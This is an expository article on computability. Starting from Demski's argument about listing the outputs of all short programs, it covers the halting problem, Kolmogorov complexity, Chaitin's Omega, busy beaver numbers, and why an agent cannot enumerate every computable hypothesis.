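# Listing the Outputs of All Short Programs, and Whether AI Must Be Limited to Computable Hypotheses

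## What are computable models, and who asked whether AI should be limited to them?

A computable model is a description of some part of the world whose predictions a computer program can work out, given enough time and memory. Examples include a weather simulation and the rule that a coin lands heads half the time. Theorists who study ideal forms of artificial intelligence (AI) often let the machine consider all computable models and no others, because the class of all computer programs seems as broad as anyone could need. Abram Demski, later an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in an October 2007 blog post, *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model*.

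Demski's example is the list of all numbers that programs smaller than 100 kilobytes can print. The obvious way to produce it is to generate every program under that size, run them all and record their outputs. But some of the programs never finish, so waiting for all of them would take forever. Stopping early may miss some numbers, because no general test can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually finish.

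Demski drew three claims from this. First, the list is definable but not computable, so definable models form a wider class than computable ones. Second, physicists and mathematicians use models of this wider kind all the time. Demski took this ability to be a basic human faculty, necessary for understanding the universe, and concluded that an AI should have it too, though the post allows that training may instead have warped physicists and mathematicians into building meaningless models. Third, most theories that restrict an AI to computable models are themselves uncomputable, so engineers can only approximate them. Demski found this ironic, because a human could understand the principle behind such a design while the AI built on it could not. Demski did not conclude that computers cannot match human thought, and the post ends by proposing an AI that builds its models in formal logic.

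### Programs and halting

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a version with an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines each step from the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state. In each step, the head either writes a symbol or moves one cell left or right. The machine stops if no rule applies.

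A machine's table is finite, so we can write it as a string of bits and number the machines by putting these strings in order. Turing showed that one universal machine, given the number of any machine and an input, can reproduce step by step what that machine does with that input. Below, a program is a finite string of bits for one fixed universal machine, and its size is its length in bits. Demski's 100 kilobytes are 800,000 bits.

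A program halts if it finishes after finitely many steps. No program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the run will halt. To see why, suppose that some program H could. Then a programmer could build a new program q around H, which takes the text of any program p as its input:

```
q(p):   if H answers "p halts when run on p", loop forever
        if H answers "p does not halt when run on p", halt
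```

When q runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that q halts, and halts at once if H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. An input can always be written into the program, so no program can decide halting for programs that take no input either, which are the kind in Demski's list. Strachey (1965) gave an input-free version of the argument in a letter to a computing journal.

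Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper. Turing's machines run forever by design, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program can tell which machines go on printing digits without end, and that no program can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The symbol question and the halting problem are easily converted into each other, so Hamkins and Nenu give Turing qualified credit. The self-defeating argument is in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 book.

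The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual cases are easy. Hamkins and Nenu point out that an endless loop is easy to detect if the program keeps returning to exactly the same configuration. Programs that run forever without repeating a configuration are harder to detect. For example, a program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would never repeat a configuration, and knowing whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

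### Computable, definable, enumerable

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, called a real number computable if its decimals are "calculable by finite means". The number π qualifies, as does every fraction. Mathematicians now use a slightly different definition that picks out the same numbers but asks for a program that gives an approximation as close as anyone requests. This avoids a problem with carrying. Adding 0.222… to 0.777… digit by digit seems to give 0.999…, but a larger digit far down either number would turn the sum into 1.000…. Reading finitely many digits therefore can't settle even the first digit of the sum, though it does give a close approximation.

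Something is definable if a finite description in a formal language specifies it exactly, even if no program can compute it. One example is the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. This description fixes every digit, so the number is definable, but it is not computable, because a program that produced all the digits would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

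A similar distinction applies to sets. A set is decidable if some program can take any candidate and always answer correctly whether it belongs. The set of prime numbers is decidable. A set is computably enumerable if some program prints all its members one by one, even if it never indicates that it has finished. The set of programs that halt is computably enumerable. A program can list them by running program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, printing a program's number when it halts. The number of every halting program is eventually printed. But if a program's number has not been printed after a billion rounds, the program may still halt later, which is why this set is not decidable.

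Programs also differ in whether they halt on every input. A program that doubles whatever number it receives always halts. A program that receives a whole number and counts upward until it finds that number's square root halts on 9 but runs forever on 10. This fault is easy to see and to fix by making the program stop once the squares get too large. But no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts on all inputs, and this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. This makes it difficult to use programs as predictors, because a predictor that runs forever on some data gives no prediction there.

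### Hypotheses as programs

Suppose the data arrive as a stream of bits. The simplest kind of hypothesis is a program that prints a stream of bits. For example, a program that prints 0101… forever represents the hypothesis that the data will keep alternating, so after 0101 it predicts a 0. Most useful hypotheses are programs that take the data so far and return a probability for each possible next bit. A program that always returns one half represents the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses, and it does not need to predict how any toss will land.

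An agent that considers several hypotheses needs to weigh them. A hypothesis's prior probability is its weight before any data come in. Suppose an agent gives a prior of 1/4 to the alternating program and 3/4 to the fair coin, and then sees 0101. Those four bits have probability 1 under the alternating program and 1/16 under the fair coin. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 16/64 for the alternating program and 3/64 for the coin. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 16/19, or about 84 percent, and 3/19. The agent's probability that a 0 comes next is now about 92 percent.

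Updating works by multiplication, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data. The hypotheses with a positive prior make up the agent's hypothesis class, and they are the only ones the agent can ever come to believe. Limiting an AI to computable models means giving every other hypothesis a prior of zero. That would exclude, for instance, a coin whose chance of heads is exactly the uncomputable number defined above. The hypothesis is definite, but no program can calculate that chance to whatever precision is requested. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, is the best-known theory with a restriction of this general kind. It gives more weight to shorter programs.

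### Two Church–Turing theses

There are two arguments that computable models are enough, one from the nature of calculation and one from the nature of the world. Both are called the Church–Turing thesis, and people confuse them.

The original thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gets to the result in finitely many steps, and could in principle be followed by a person with pencil and paper, without insight. Long division is an example. Logicians hardly doubt the thesis, in part because every serious attempt to make "effective" precise has led to the same class of functions, even from very different starting points.

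The physical thesis is about nature. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three forms of it. The modest form is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing system computes. The bold form is that a universal machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The super-bold form is that a universal machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour, which requires much more than simulation. For example, a program can simulate a universal Turing machine, with its endless tape, step by step, but no program can tell for every input whether that machine will ever halt. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that the universe violates even the super-bold form, but they think it is too early to call any of the three true. *What does it mean for a system to compute?*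 (2025) also leaves all three open.

An imaginary device illustrates the difference between what a person can calculate and what physics allows. Suppose a Turing machine takes one second over its first step, half a second over the next, and half as long again for each later step. After two seconds it has completed infinitely many steps. To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes a 0, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the simulation ends. The correct answer is on the tape after two seconds. This device doesn't contradict the original thesis, which covers only what a clerk with a pencil could do, because no clerk could work that way. Only physics could rule it out. Quantum computers don't pose this kind of challenge to either thesis. As Bédard notes, a Turing machine can simulate them, though it may need exponentially more time.

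Researchers disagree about how separate the original thesis is from the physical one. The physicist David Deutsch holds that the laws of physics alone determine what computers can do, and Bédard accordingly treats the original thesis as a special case of a physical principle. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) disputes Copeland's view that the original thesis is only about human calculation. In *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025), Gurevich calls the two theses "vastly different". Gurevich and Nachum Dershowitz had earlier published a derivation of the original thesis from axioms. The computer scientist Peter Shor objected that the axioms leave out probabilistic and quantum computation, and Gurevich answers that Shor had the physical thesis in mind.

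## Why does running every short program never give a complete list of outputs?

Let L(n), the output list, be the set of all strings that halting programs of at most n bits print. The obvious way to find L(n) is to run the programs one after another. The first step, writing out every program of at most n bits, is easy. There are 2^k programs of k bits, so the total, including the empty program, is 2^(n+1) − 1, which is 7 for n = 2 and 2,047 for n = 10. Demski's limit of 100 kilobytes allows 2^800,001 − 1 programs, which is far too many to run in practice but still finite.

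The procedure gets stuck at the first program that never halts. If the fifth of the 2,047 programs is an endless loop, the remaining 2,042 never run, even if each would halt immediately.

A time limit would make the list complete if someone had proved that every program that halts does so within that limit. Such a limit is known for very small machines. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) describes running every Turing machine with four states and two symbols, which took about nine days at up to 1.4 billion machines a day. The researchers could safely stop each machine after a certain number of steps because earlier work had established how long a halting machine of that size can run. For larger programs, we would need another way to know when to stop.

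### Running all the programs at once

A better procedure runs the programs in parallel, like the earlier method for listing all halting programs. Computer scientists call this dovetailing. Here there are finitely many programs, so they can all start in the first round and advance one step per round.

A program that loops forever no longer blocks the others. If a program halts after a billion steps, its output goes on the list in the billionth round. Because the list is finite, the last new output appears in some round, and the list is complete from then on.

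But we can't tell when we have reached that round. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,047 programs have halted after a million rounds. The other 547 may all run forever, in which case the list is already complete. Or one of them may print something new in the next round, or after 10^100 more rounds. The list so far is the same in each case.

Stopping early can miss far more than the "number or two" mentioned in *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model*. Suppose we run all programs of up to 2,000 bits in parallel, and stop after the time needed to complete the list of outputs for programs of up to 1,500 bits. A theorem in Vereshchagin and Shen's survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) implies that about 2^500 strings are still missing, up to a factor of at most some fixed power of 2,000. That is a number with about 150 digits, though it is a tiny share of the full list, which has roughly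 2^2,000 members.

If we knew how many different strings L(n) contains, we could list them all by running the programs in parallel until that many different strings had appeared, and then stopping. This count is less than 2^(n+1), so we can write it in n + 1 bits. But Vereshchagin and Shen show that every program that prints it is at least about n bits long, so it can't be compressed much. Therefore, once n is large, no short program can compute the count from n.

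### A string that must be missing

Demski was right that the list is uncomputable, but the failure of running every short program doesn't prove it, because some other method might still produce the list. The halting problem does not immediately rule out such a method, since L(n) does not require us to know which programs halt. If one program has already printed a string, whether another program will print the same string makes no difference to the list.

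The proof starts by counting. Each program prints at most one string, so L(n) has at most 2^(n+1) − 1 members. But there are 2^(n+1) strings of exactly n + 1 bits, so at least one of these is missing from L(n). For n = 10, there are at most 2,047 outputs and 2,048 strings of 11 bits.

In practice many more are missing because, as Bédard points out in a similar count, some programs never halt, some print the same string as others, and some print strings of a different length. Nearly all slightly longer strings are missing too. L(2,000) has fewer than 2^2,001 members, so it contains less than one in a thousand of the 2^2,011 strings of 2,011 bits. A string made by recording 2,011 coin tosses is therefore almost certainly not in L(2,000).

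A program that could find such a string reliably, for any n, would be a different matter. Suppose that some program computes L(n) from n. Then a programmer could add a few lines to it:

```
missing(n):   compute the list L(n)
              go through the strings of n+1 bits in order
              print the first one that is not on the list, and halt
```

Suppose all of these instructions, including the method for computing L(n), take 1,000 bits. To run them for n = 2,000, we also have to write the number 2,000 into the program. In binary it has eleven digits, 11111010000, but the program must also mark where the number ends. A code that Bédard describes does this by putting ten zeros in front. The machine counts the zeros before the first 1, then reads that 1 and the ten digits after it. This takes 21 bits in total.

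The whole program is then at most 1,022 bits long. It halts and prints a string, so that string is in L(2,000), which contains everything that halting programs of up to 2,000 bits print. But the program is built to print a string that is not in L(2,000). This is a contradiction, so no program can compute L(n) from n.

The same argument works if the instructions take more than 1,000 bits. If they took a million bits, we could choose n = 2,000,000, which takes 41 bits to write in the same code. The program would then have 1,000,041 bits, well under two million. Because the instructions have a fixed length and n takes very few bits to write, the program is always shorter than n bits once n is large enough.

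### Berry's paradox

The proof is a precise version of Berry's paradox, an old puzzle about language. Bédard presents the puzzle using the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables or fewer. Such a number must exist, because there are infinitely many numbers but only finitely many descriptions of that length. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) makes the same point by noting that there are fewer than 128^200 English phrases of under two hundred characters. Yet the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" has only nineteen syllables and seems to describe the number.

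In English the puzzle depends on the word "described", which has no exact meaning. If we replace it with "printed by a program that halts", the contradiction disappears. The phrase "the first string of 2,001 bits that no program of up to 2,000 bits prints" is short and picks out exactly one string. But the phrase is not a program, and the proof shows that any program that prints this string must be longer than 2,000 bits.

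The same reasoning applies to the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. We can think of it as the size of the best possible compressed version of x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million coin tosses have complexity close to a million bits.

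A string x is in L(n) exactly when K(x) is at most n. The proof above used the list only to check which strings of n + 1 bits were on it, and a program that computed K could do the same. So no program can compute K(x) for every x. *What Can You Do with an Oracle for the Random Strings?* (Sheffield and Wang, 2024) condenses the argument to one instruction: search for a string that looks random and is 100 times longer than this program, then print it. A string "looks random" if no program shorter than the string prints it.

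Vitányi (2020) writes in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that Solomonoff informally suggested this result in 1964 and Andrey Kolmogorov stated it without proof in 1965. The first written proof may be in a 1970 paper by Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin.

Vitányi also proves the stronger result that a program that never returns a wrong value for K(x), but may run forever on some strings, can return a value for only finitely many strings. If it succeeded on infinitely many, some of its values would be arbitrarily large, because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given number. A short program could then run it on all strings in parallel until it returned a value above, say, a billion, and print the string that has that value. This is a contradiction, because a string that a short program can print cannot have a complexity above a billion.

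K(x) can still be known in some cases, and running programs in parallel gives estimates of it. We run all programs up to slightly more than the length of x for t steps each, and take the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. If none has, we use the maximum length. As t grows, the estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But as with L(n), no program can always recognise when this has happened. If one could, we could compute K(x) by waiting for it to confirm the estimate.

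### Why the list would solve the halting problem

Computing L(n) is equivalent to solving the halting problem, because a method for either would give a method for the other.

With a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any program halts, we could make a complete list of outputs. We would discard all the short programs that never halt, run the rest one at a time, and record their outputs.

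For the other direction, suppose we can compute L(n) and want to know whether a program p halts. We might try building a new program that runs p and then prints the text of p. If p halts, the new program prints that text, so it seems that we only need to look for it on the list.

This fails because a program can print the text of p without running p. Suppose p has 500 bits and the new program has 560. A program that contains the text of p and only prints it might have 530 bits. The text of p is then in L(560) whether or not p halts, so finding it there doesn't show that p halts.

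A correct argument uses how long the outputs take to appear. For a size limit m, we compute L(m) and then run all programs of up to m bits in parallel until every string in L(m) has appeared. T is the number of steps each program has run by then. Any program slightly shorter than m bits that has not halted after T steps will never halt.

To see why, suppose that some program p takes longer than T steps but does halt. Then p could serve as a clock in the following program:

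```
clock(p, m):   run p until it halts, and let t be the number of steps
               run every program of up to m bits for t steps
               print the first string of m+1 bits that none of them printed, and halt
```

Since t is greater than T, every string in L(m) appears during the second line, so the string printed at the end is not in L(m). But the clock program consists only of p, the number m and some fixed instructions. If its length is at most m bits, whatever it prints is in L(m). This is a contradiction, so no such p exists.

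If m is 2,000, the instructions take 1,000 bits and the number m takes 22, which leaves 978 bits for p. To find out whether a program of up to 978 bits halts, we would compute L(2,000), find T and run the program for T steps. If it were still running, we would know that it runs forever. For longer programs we would choose a larger m.

The clock program never uses the method for computing L(m), and the proof does not require anyone to be able to write the clock program. *Using Kolmogorov complexity to solve the Halting problem* gives a similar proof based on the slowest halting program of a given size. We do not know which program that is, so we cannot build the program the proof describes, but the contradiction requires only that it exists.

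On the same assumption about the instructions, anyone with Demski's complete list for 100 kilobytes could determine whether any given program of up to 798,961 bits halts. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture fits easily within that limit, so they could settle the conjecture by a finite but hopelessly long computation.

Vereshchagin and Shen reduce the gap between m and the length of p further, to a fixed number of bits however large m is. They leave m out of the clock program and use the clock's reading as an upper bound on m. The time needed to complete L(m) therefore closely matches the longest running time of any halting program of about m bits. It also closely matches the largest number that a program of about m bits can print, which is one version of the busy beaver number. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) describes the link between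 this running time and this number. One program can count another's steps and print the total, and a program that can print a huge number can also count down from it before halting.

### From complexity to halting

A method for computing K(x) would also solve the halting problem, but this is harder to see. Such a method could check whether any particular string is in L(n). However, short programs can print extremely long strings, so checking candidates one by one would not by itself show when the list was complete.

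Chaitin, Arslanov and Calude (1995) gave two proofs in *Program-Size Complexity Computes the Halting Problem*. Chaitin's proof avoids the difficulty by considering only the strings of exactly n bits, of which there are finitely many. We compute K(x) for each string x, then run programs in parallel until, for every x, a program of length K(x) has printed it. Let β(n) be the time this takes.

Anyone who knows n and any number at least as large as β(n) can find the n-bit string with the highest complexity. Specifying that string takes about n bits, so specifying any such number must take about n bits too. If a program halts after t steps, we can specify t by giving the program and an instruction to count its steps. A program much shorter than n bits therefore cannot halt at time β(n) or later, so if it is still running then, it will run forever.

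A method for computing L(n) would give K(x), because we could compute L(0), L(1), L(2) and so on until x appeared. A method for computing K(x) would decide halting, and a halting oracle would give L(n). So an oracle for any one of these three problems is enough to compute the other two.

The equivalence assumes unlimited time, and these conversions are extremely slow. Researchers have therefore asked whether a device that identifies the random-looking strings could be used to decide halting in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Sheffield and Wang reported in 2024 that the computer scientist Eric Allender had offered $1,000 for settling whether this is possible on every universal machine.

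A device that recognizes random-looking strings does not always let a program decide halting in polynomial time. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) constructs a universal machine on which even a stronger device, one that answers every question of the form "is K(x) at most k?", is not enough. If a program could use this device to decide halting in polynomial time, a program could also count the strings in L(m) in polynomial time, by repeatedly asking whether there are at least a given number and halving the range of possible answers. Milovanov designed the machine so that every polynomial-time program using the device gets this count wrong for some m. Earlier researchers had shown that on certain other universal machines, a device for the random-looking strings does decide halting in polynomial time, so whether halting can be decided this quickly depends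 on the choice of machine.

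## Each list is finite, so what exactly cannot be computed?

*Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* gives the outputs of all programs under 100 kilobytes as an example of something that is definable but not computable. Taken literally, this is a slip. With a fixed limit, the list is finite, and for any finite list there is a program that contains its whole text, prints it and halts. Here that program would be far too large to store anywhere, but computability sets no limit on program size. Computing the function from n to L(n), however, would require a single program that returns the right list for every n, and no such program exists.

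A single yes-or-no question is computable for the same trivial reason. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture either halts or doesn't, so one of two tiny programs, "print yes" and "print no", correctly answers whether it halts, though we don't know which one. Uncomputability arises only when one program has to answer infinitely many questions, because no finite table can hold all the answers.

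This doesn't help anyone who wants a particular list. For n = 10, there are 2,048 candidate programs, numbered 0 to 2,047. Candidate k runs all programs of up to 10 bits in parallel until k different strings have appeared, then prints them and halts. One of them prints exactly L(10). If L(10) has 900 members, candidates 0 to 899 halt with incomplete lists, candidate 900 prints L(10), and the rest run forever. To pick out candidate 900, we would have to know that candidate 901 never halts.

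### The missing n + 1 bits

The information we lack is surprisingly small. Like the number of strings in L(n), the number of programs of at most n bits that halt fits in n + 1 bits and is enough to finish the list. It also settles which of the programs halt. If someone told us this number, h, we could use it as follows:

```
finish(n, h):   run every program of up to n bits in parallel
                stop when h of them have halted
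                print all their outputs, leaving out repeats
```

Any program still running at that point will run forever. For n = 10, eleven bits are therefore enough to answer 2,047 halting questions. In the earlier example, 1,500 programs had halted after a million rounds. If h is 1,500, the list is complete. If h is 1,501, exactly one more program will halt, and we should keep waiting for it however long it takes. According to *From Philosophy to Program Size*, the answers to N halting questions are never N independent facts, because together they contain only about log₂ N bits of information.

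The same trick gives a compact program for Demski's list. If the instructions take 1,000 bits, the number 800,000 takes 39 and h takes 800,001, the program has 801,040 bits. So a program slightly over 100 kilobytes prints everything that programs of up to 100 kilobytes print. A much shorter program could not print the list, because with a few extra instructions it would print a string missing from the list while still being under 100 kilobytes.

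### Chaitin's halting probability

The number h is different for each n, but the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a single number, Ω, whose digits can be used in place of h for every n.

The definition requires self-delimiting programs: the machine determines where a program ends, and no program is the beginning of a longer one. If we feed such a machine coin tosses one bit at a time, a particular k-bit program comes up with probability 2^−k. Ω is the probability that the machine eventually halts, which is the sum of 2^−k over all halting programs, where k is each program's length. Without the self-delimiting rule, the sum would be infinite.

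The first n binary digits of Ω settle the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* describes a procedure in stages. At stage K, we run every program of up to K bits for K seconds and add up 2^−k for each k-bit program that has halted. This total never falls, and it approaches Ω from below. We stop when it reaches the value given by the n digits we know.

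For example, suppose Ω begins 0.101 in binary. That is 5/8, so Ω lies between 5/8 and 6/8. Once the total reaches 5/8, no further program of up to three bits can halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and raise the total to 6/8 or more, which is above Ω.

Since n binary digits of Ω are enough to find L(n), a program that prints those digits must be about n bits long. Any fixed number of digits is still computable, just as any single list is. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 binary digits of Ω for one particular machine. The researchers determined which programs of up to 84 bits halt, but longer programs also add to the sum and can change earlier digits. By proving a limit on how much the longer programs could add, they showed that the first 64 digits were certain.

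### How long the wait can be

Both procedures are guaranteed to finish, but they can take an extremely long time. The usual way to measure this time is the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape.

If a machine with n states is still running after S(n) steps, it will run forever. So no computable function f can be at least as large as S(n) for every n. If one were, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for f(n) steps, but no algorithm can decide this for every machine. In fact, S(n) eventually overtakes every computable function.

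Each individual value, however, concerns only finitely many machines. The proved values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved the five-state value, the most recent of these.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules that the machine never uses. The collaboration avoided these duplicates by starting with an empty table and running the machine until it needed a missing rule. It then made one copy for each relevant way of filling in that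 rule and repeated the process with each copy. This reduced the number of machines to 181,385,789.

The next step was to write programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of machine that never halt. Most look for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and that no step of the machine leaves. If such a set exists, the machine can't halt. None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

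In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a version of the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq repeats the enumeration and runs the deciders itself, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the statement of the theorem and its definitions.

Since 44 bits are enough to number all 16.7 trillion tables, this result is like completing the output list for one small size of program. A large group took two years to reach it, and the methods do not automatically carry over to the next size.

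### Six states

Nobody knows S(6), but it is enormous. Blanchard and colleagues give a lower bound built from two towers of twos, in which each two is the exponent of the one below. The first tower is 65,536 twos high. Its value is the height of the second tower, and S(6) is greater than the value of the second tower. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys also discovered the machine behind this bound, in June 2025.

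According to BusyBeaverWiki, the number of undecided six-state machines fell from 1,326 at the end of December 2025 to 608 on 30 October 2026, counting machines known to behave equivalently as one. Much of the recent progress came from contributors using AI systems to find proofs.

Some of the remaining machines look much harder. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance that it will ever halt is less than one in 10^224,000,000. But no one has proved that it won't, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult problem about a similar sequence.

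AI systems have also found more machines of this kind. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that analyses a machine's run, proposes arithmetic rules that summarise many steps, and proves them in the proof checker Lean. It found exact rules for eleven undecided six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Whether each machine halts is now a precise question about arithmetic, but the answer is still unknown.

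Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady later solved it. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, which has since been proved. Blanchard and colleagues now predict that nobody will ever prove S(6).

Much larger machines can still be settled one at a time. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) mentions a 120-state machine that Joseph Shunia published in September 2026. It halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In November, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the hypothesis with its model Claude. The proof shows that the machine never halts, without requiring the value of S(120).

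### Which lists can a formal theory certify?

Mathematicians working from any fixed set of axioms can prove only finitely many of these lists complete, however ingenious they are. This follows from Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which concerns proofs that a string has high Kolmogorov complexity.

The theorem applies to any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can list. For each such theory there is a number c such that the theory never proves "K(x) > n" for any particular string x and any n of at least c. The proof uses a program much like the one in Berry's paradox:

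```
search(n):   go through all proofs in the theory, one by one
             if a proof shows that K(x) > n for some string x,
             print x and halt
```

Bédard supposes, as an illustration, that a program of 5,000 bits can list the theorems of standard set theory. If the rest of the instructions take another 500 bits and writing n = 6,000 takes 25, the search program has 5,525 bits. If it found a proof that K(x) > 6,000, it would print x, so K(x) would be at most 5,525. The theory could also prove this by reproducing the program's run step by step, and would then contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof. The same argument works for every larger n, since writing n takes only a few more bits. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) makes explicit that the argument requires only that the theory be consistent, not that everything it proves be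 true.

Suppose a theory proves that some list A is exactly L(n). At least one string x of n + 1 bits is not in A, and the theory can prove this by a finite search. It therefore proves that x is not in L(n), which means that K(x) > n. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove this if n is c or more. A consistent theory can therefore prove that a list is complete only when n is below c, so it can do this for only finitely many lists.

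*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that c is at most about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine, well below Demski's limit of 800,000 bits. So although some program prints Demski's list, no one could prove from the usual axioms of mathematics that any particular list is the right one. The example is therefore better than the slip suggests. Stronger axioms could be used to prove more lists correct, but the stronger theory would have its own c.

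The busy beaver numbers give a concrete version of this limit. The standard axioms of set theory are called ZF, after Zermelo and Fraenkel. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson considers a machine that halts if and only if ZF contains a contradiction. It can search through all proofs in ZF until it finds one of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever. But a proof in ZF that it runs forever would amount to a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. ZF also cannot prove that the machine halts, unless it proves something false. If the machine has k states, ZF cannot determine S(k) either, because anyone who could prove the value of S(k) in ZF could run the machine for that many steps and prove in ZF that it never halts.

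In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose halting ZF cannot settle, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the improvements since then. The record stood at 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026, with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The smallest known machine, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October, has 215 states. So ZF can determine the busy beaver numbers up to five states but not those from 215 on. The exact cutoff is unknown, but Aaronson has conjectured that ZF already cannot determine the number for 20 states.

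### Lists with a time limit

A time limit removes the problem of programs that never halt. As *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* points out, one can find out whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year. Let L(n, t) be the set of strings that programs of at most n bits print within t steps. A program can compute L(n, t) for any n and t by running each of the finitely many programs of at most n bits for t steps. As t grows, the list gains strings and never loses any, and eventually it equals L(n).

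Choosing a very large t does not guarantee that the list is complete, because a programmer can deliberately write a short program that halts extremely late. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives some support for assuming completeness, arguing that a program becomes less likely to halt the longer it has been running. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, and each halts at most once, so the chance that any of them halts at a step chosen at random from the first 2^200 is less than one in 2^99. But this calculation treats the halting time as random, so it does not rule out a program written to halt late.

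For example, suppose we run all programs of up to 2,000 bits for 2^(2^2000) steps each. A program of perhaps 500 bits could calculate that number, count down from it to zero and then halt, but it would still be running when we stop. On the assumptions of the clock argument, any program of up to 978 bits that ever halts has done so by the time L(2,000) is complete, so our list must be missing at least one string.

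The same happens with any computable rule for choosing t from n. Once n is large enough, a program much shorter than n bits can compute the limit and run past it, so the list is incomplete for every such n. The computation still finishes and prints only genuine outputs, but it does not show which strings are missing.

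## Can an agent consider every computable hypothesis?

An agent can only weigh hypotheses it can generate, so to consider every computable hypothesis, it needs a complete list of them. Each hypothesis on the list must also return a probability for any data. No program can print a list that meets both requirements.

### Listing the programs that never get stuck

A program is total if it halts on every input. To keep the proof simple, consider programs that take a whole number and return a whole number. Suppose that some listing program prints total programs f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on without end. A programmer could use it as follows:

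```
differ(x):   run the listing program until it has printed f_x
             run f_x on the input x
             print the result plus 1, and halt
```

If f₀ returns 7 on input 0, f₁ returns 0 on input 1 and f₂ returns 31 on input 2, then differ returns 8, 1 and 32 on those inputs. It halts on every input, because every program on the list does. But it gives a different answer from f₀ on 0, from f₁ on 1, and so on, so no program on the list computes the same function, and the list is incomplete. Adding differ to the list would not complete it, because the same construction applied to the longer list gives another missing function. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because it changes the entries on the diagonal of a table whose rows are the outputs of f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on.

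So the set of total programs is not even computably enumerable, unlike the set of programs that halt. We can't confirm that a program is total by running it, because we would have to watch it halt on infinitely many inputs.

A list of all programs, total or not, is easy to print, and the diagonal argument does not apply to it. On this list, differ has its own number, say 5,000. Given the input 5,000, it has to run itself on 5,000 and add 1, which means running itself again, and so on forever. It never returns an answer, so there is no contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, the class of all programs contains a universal program, which can run every other program, but we give up the guarantee of an answer in exchange.

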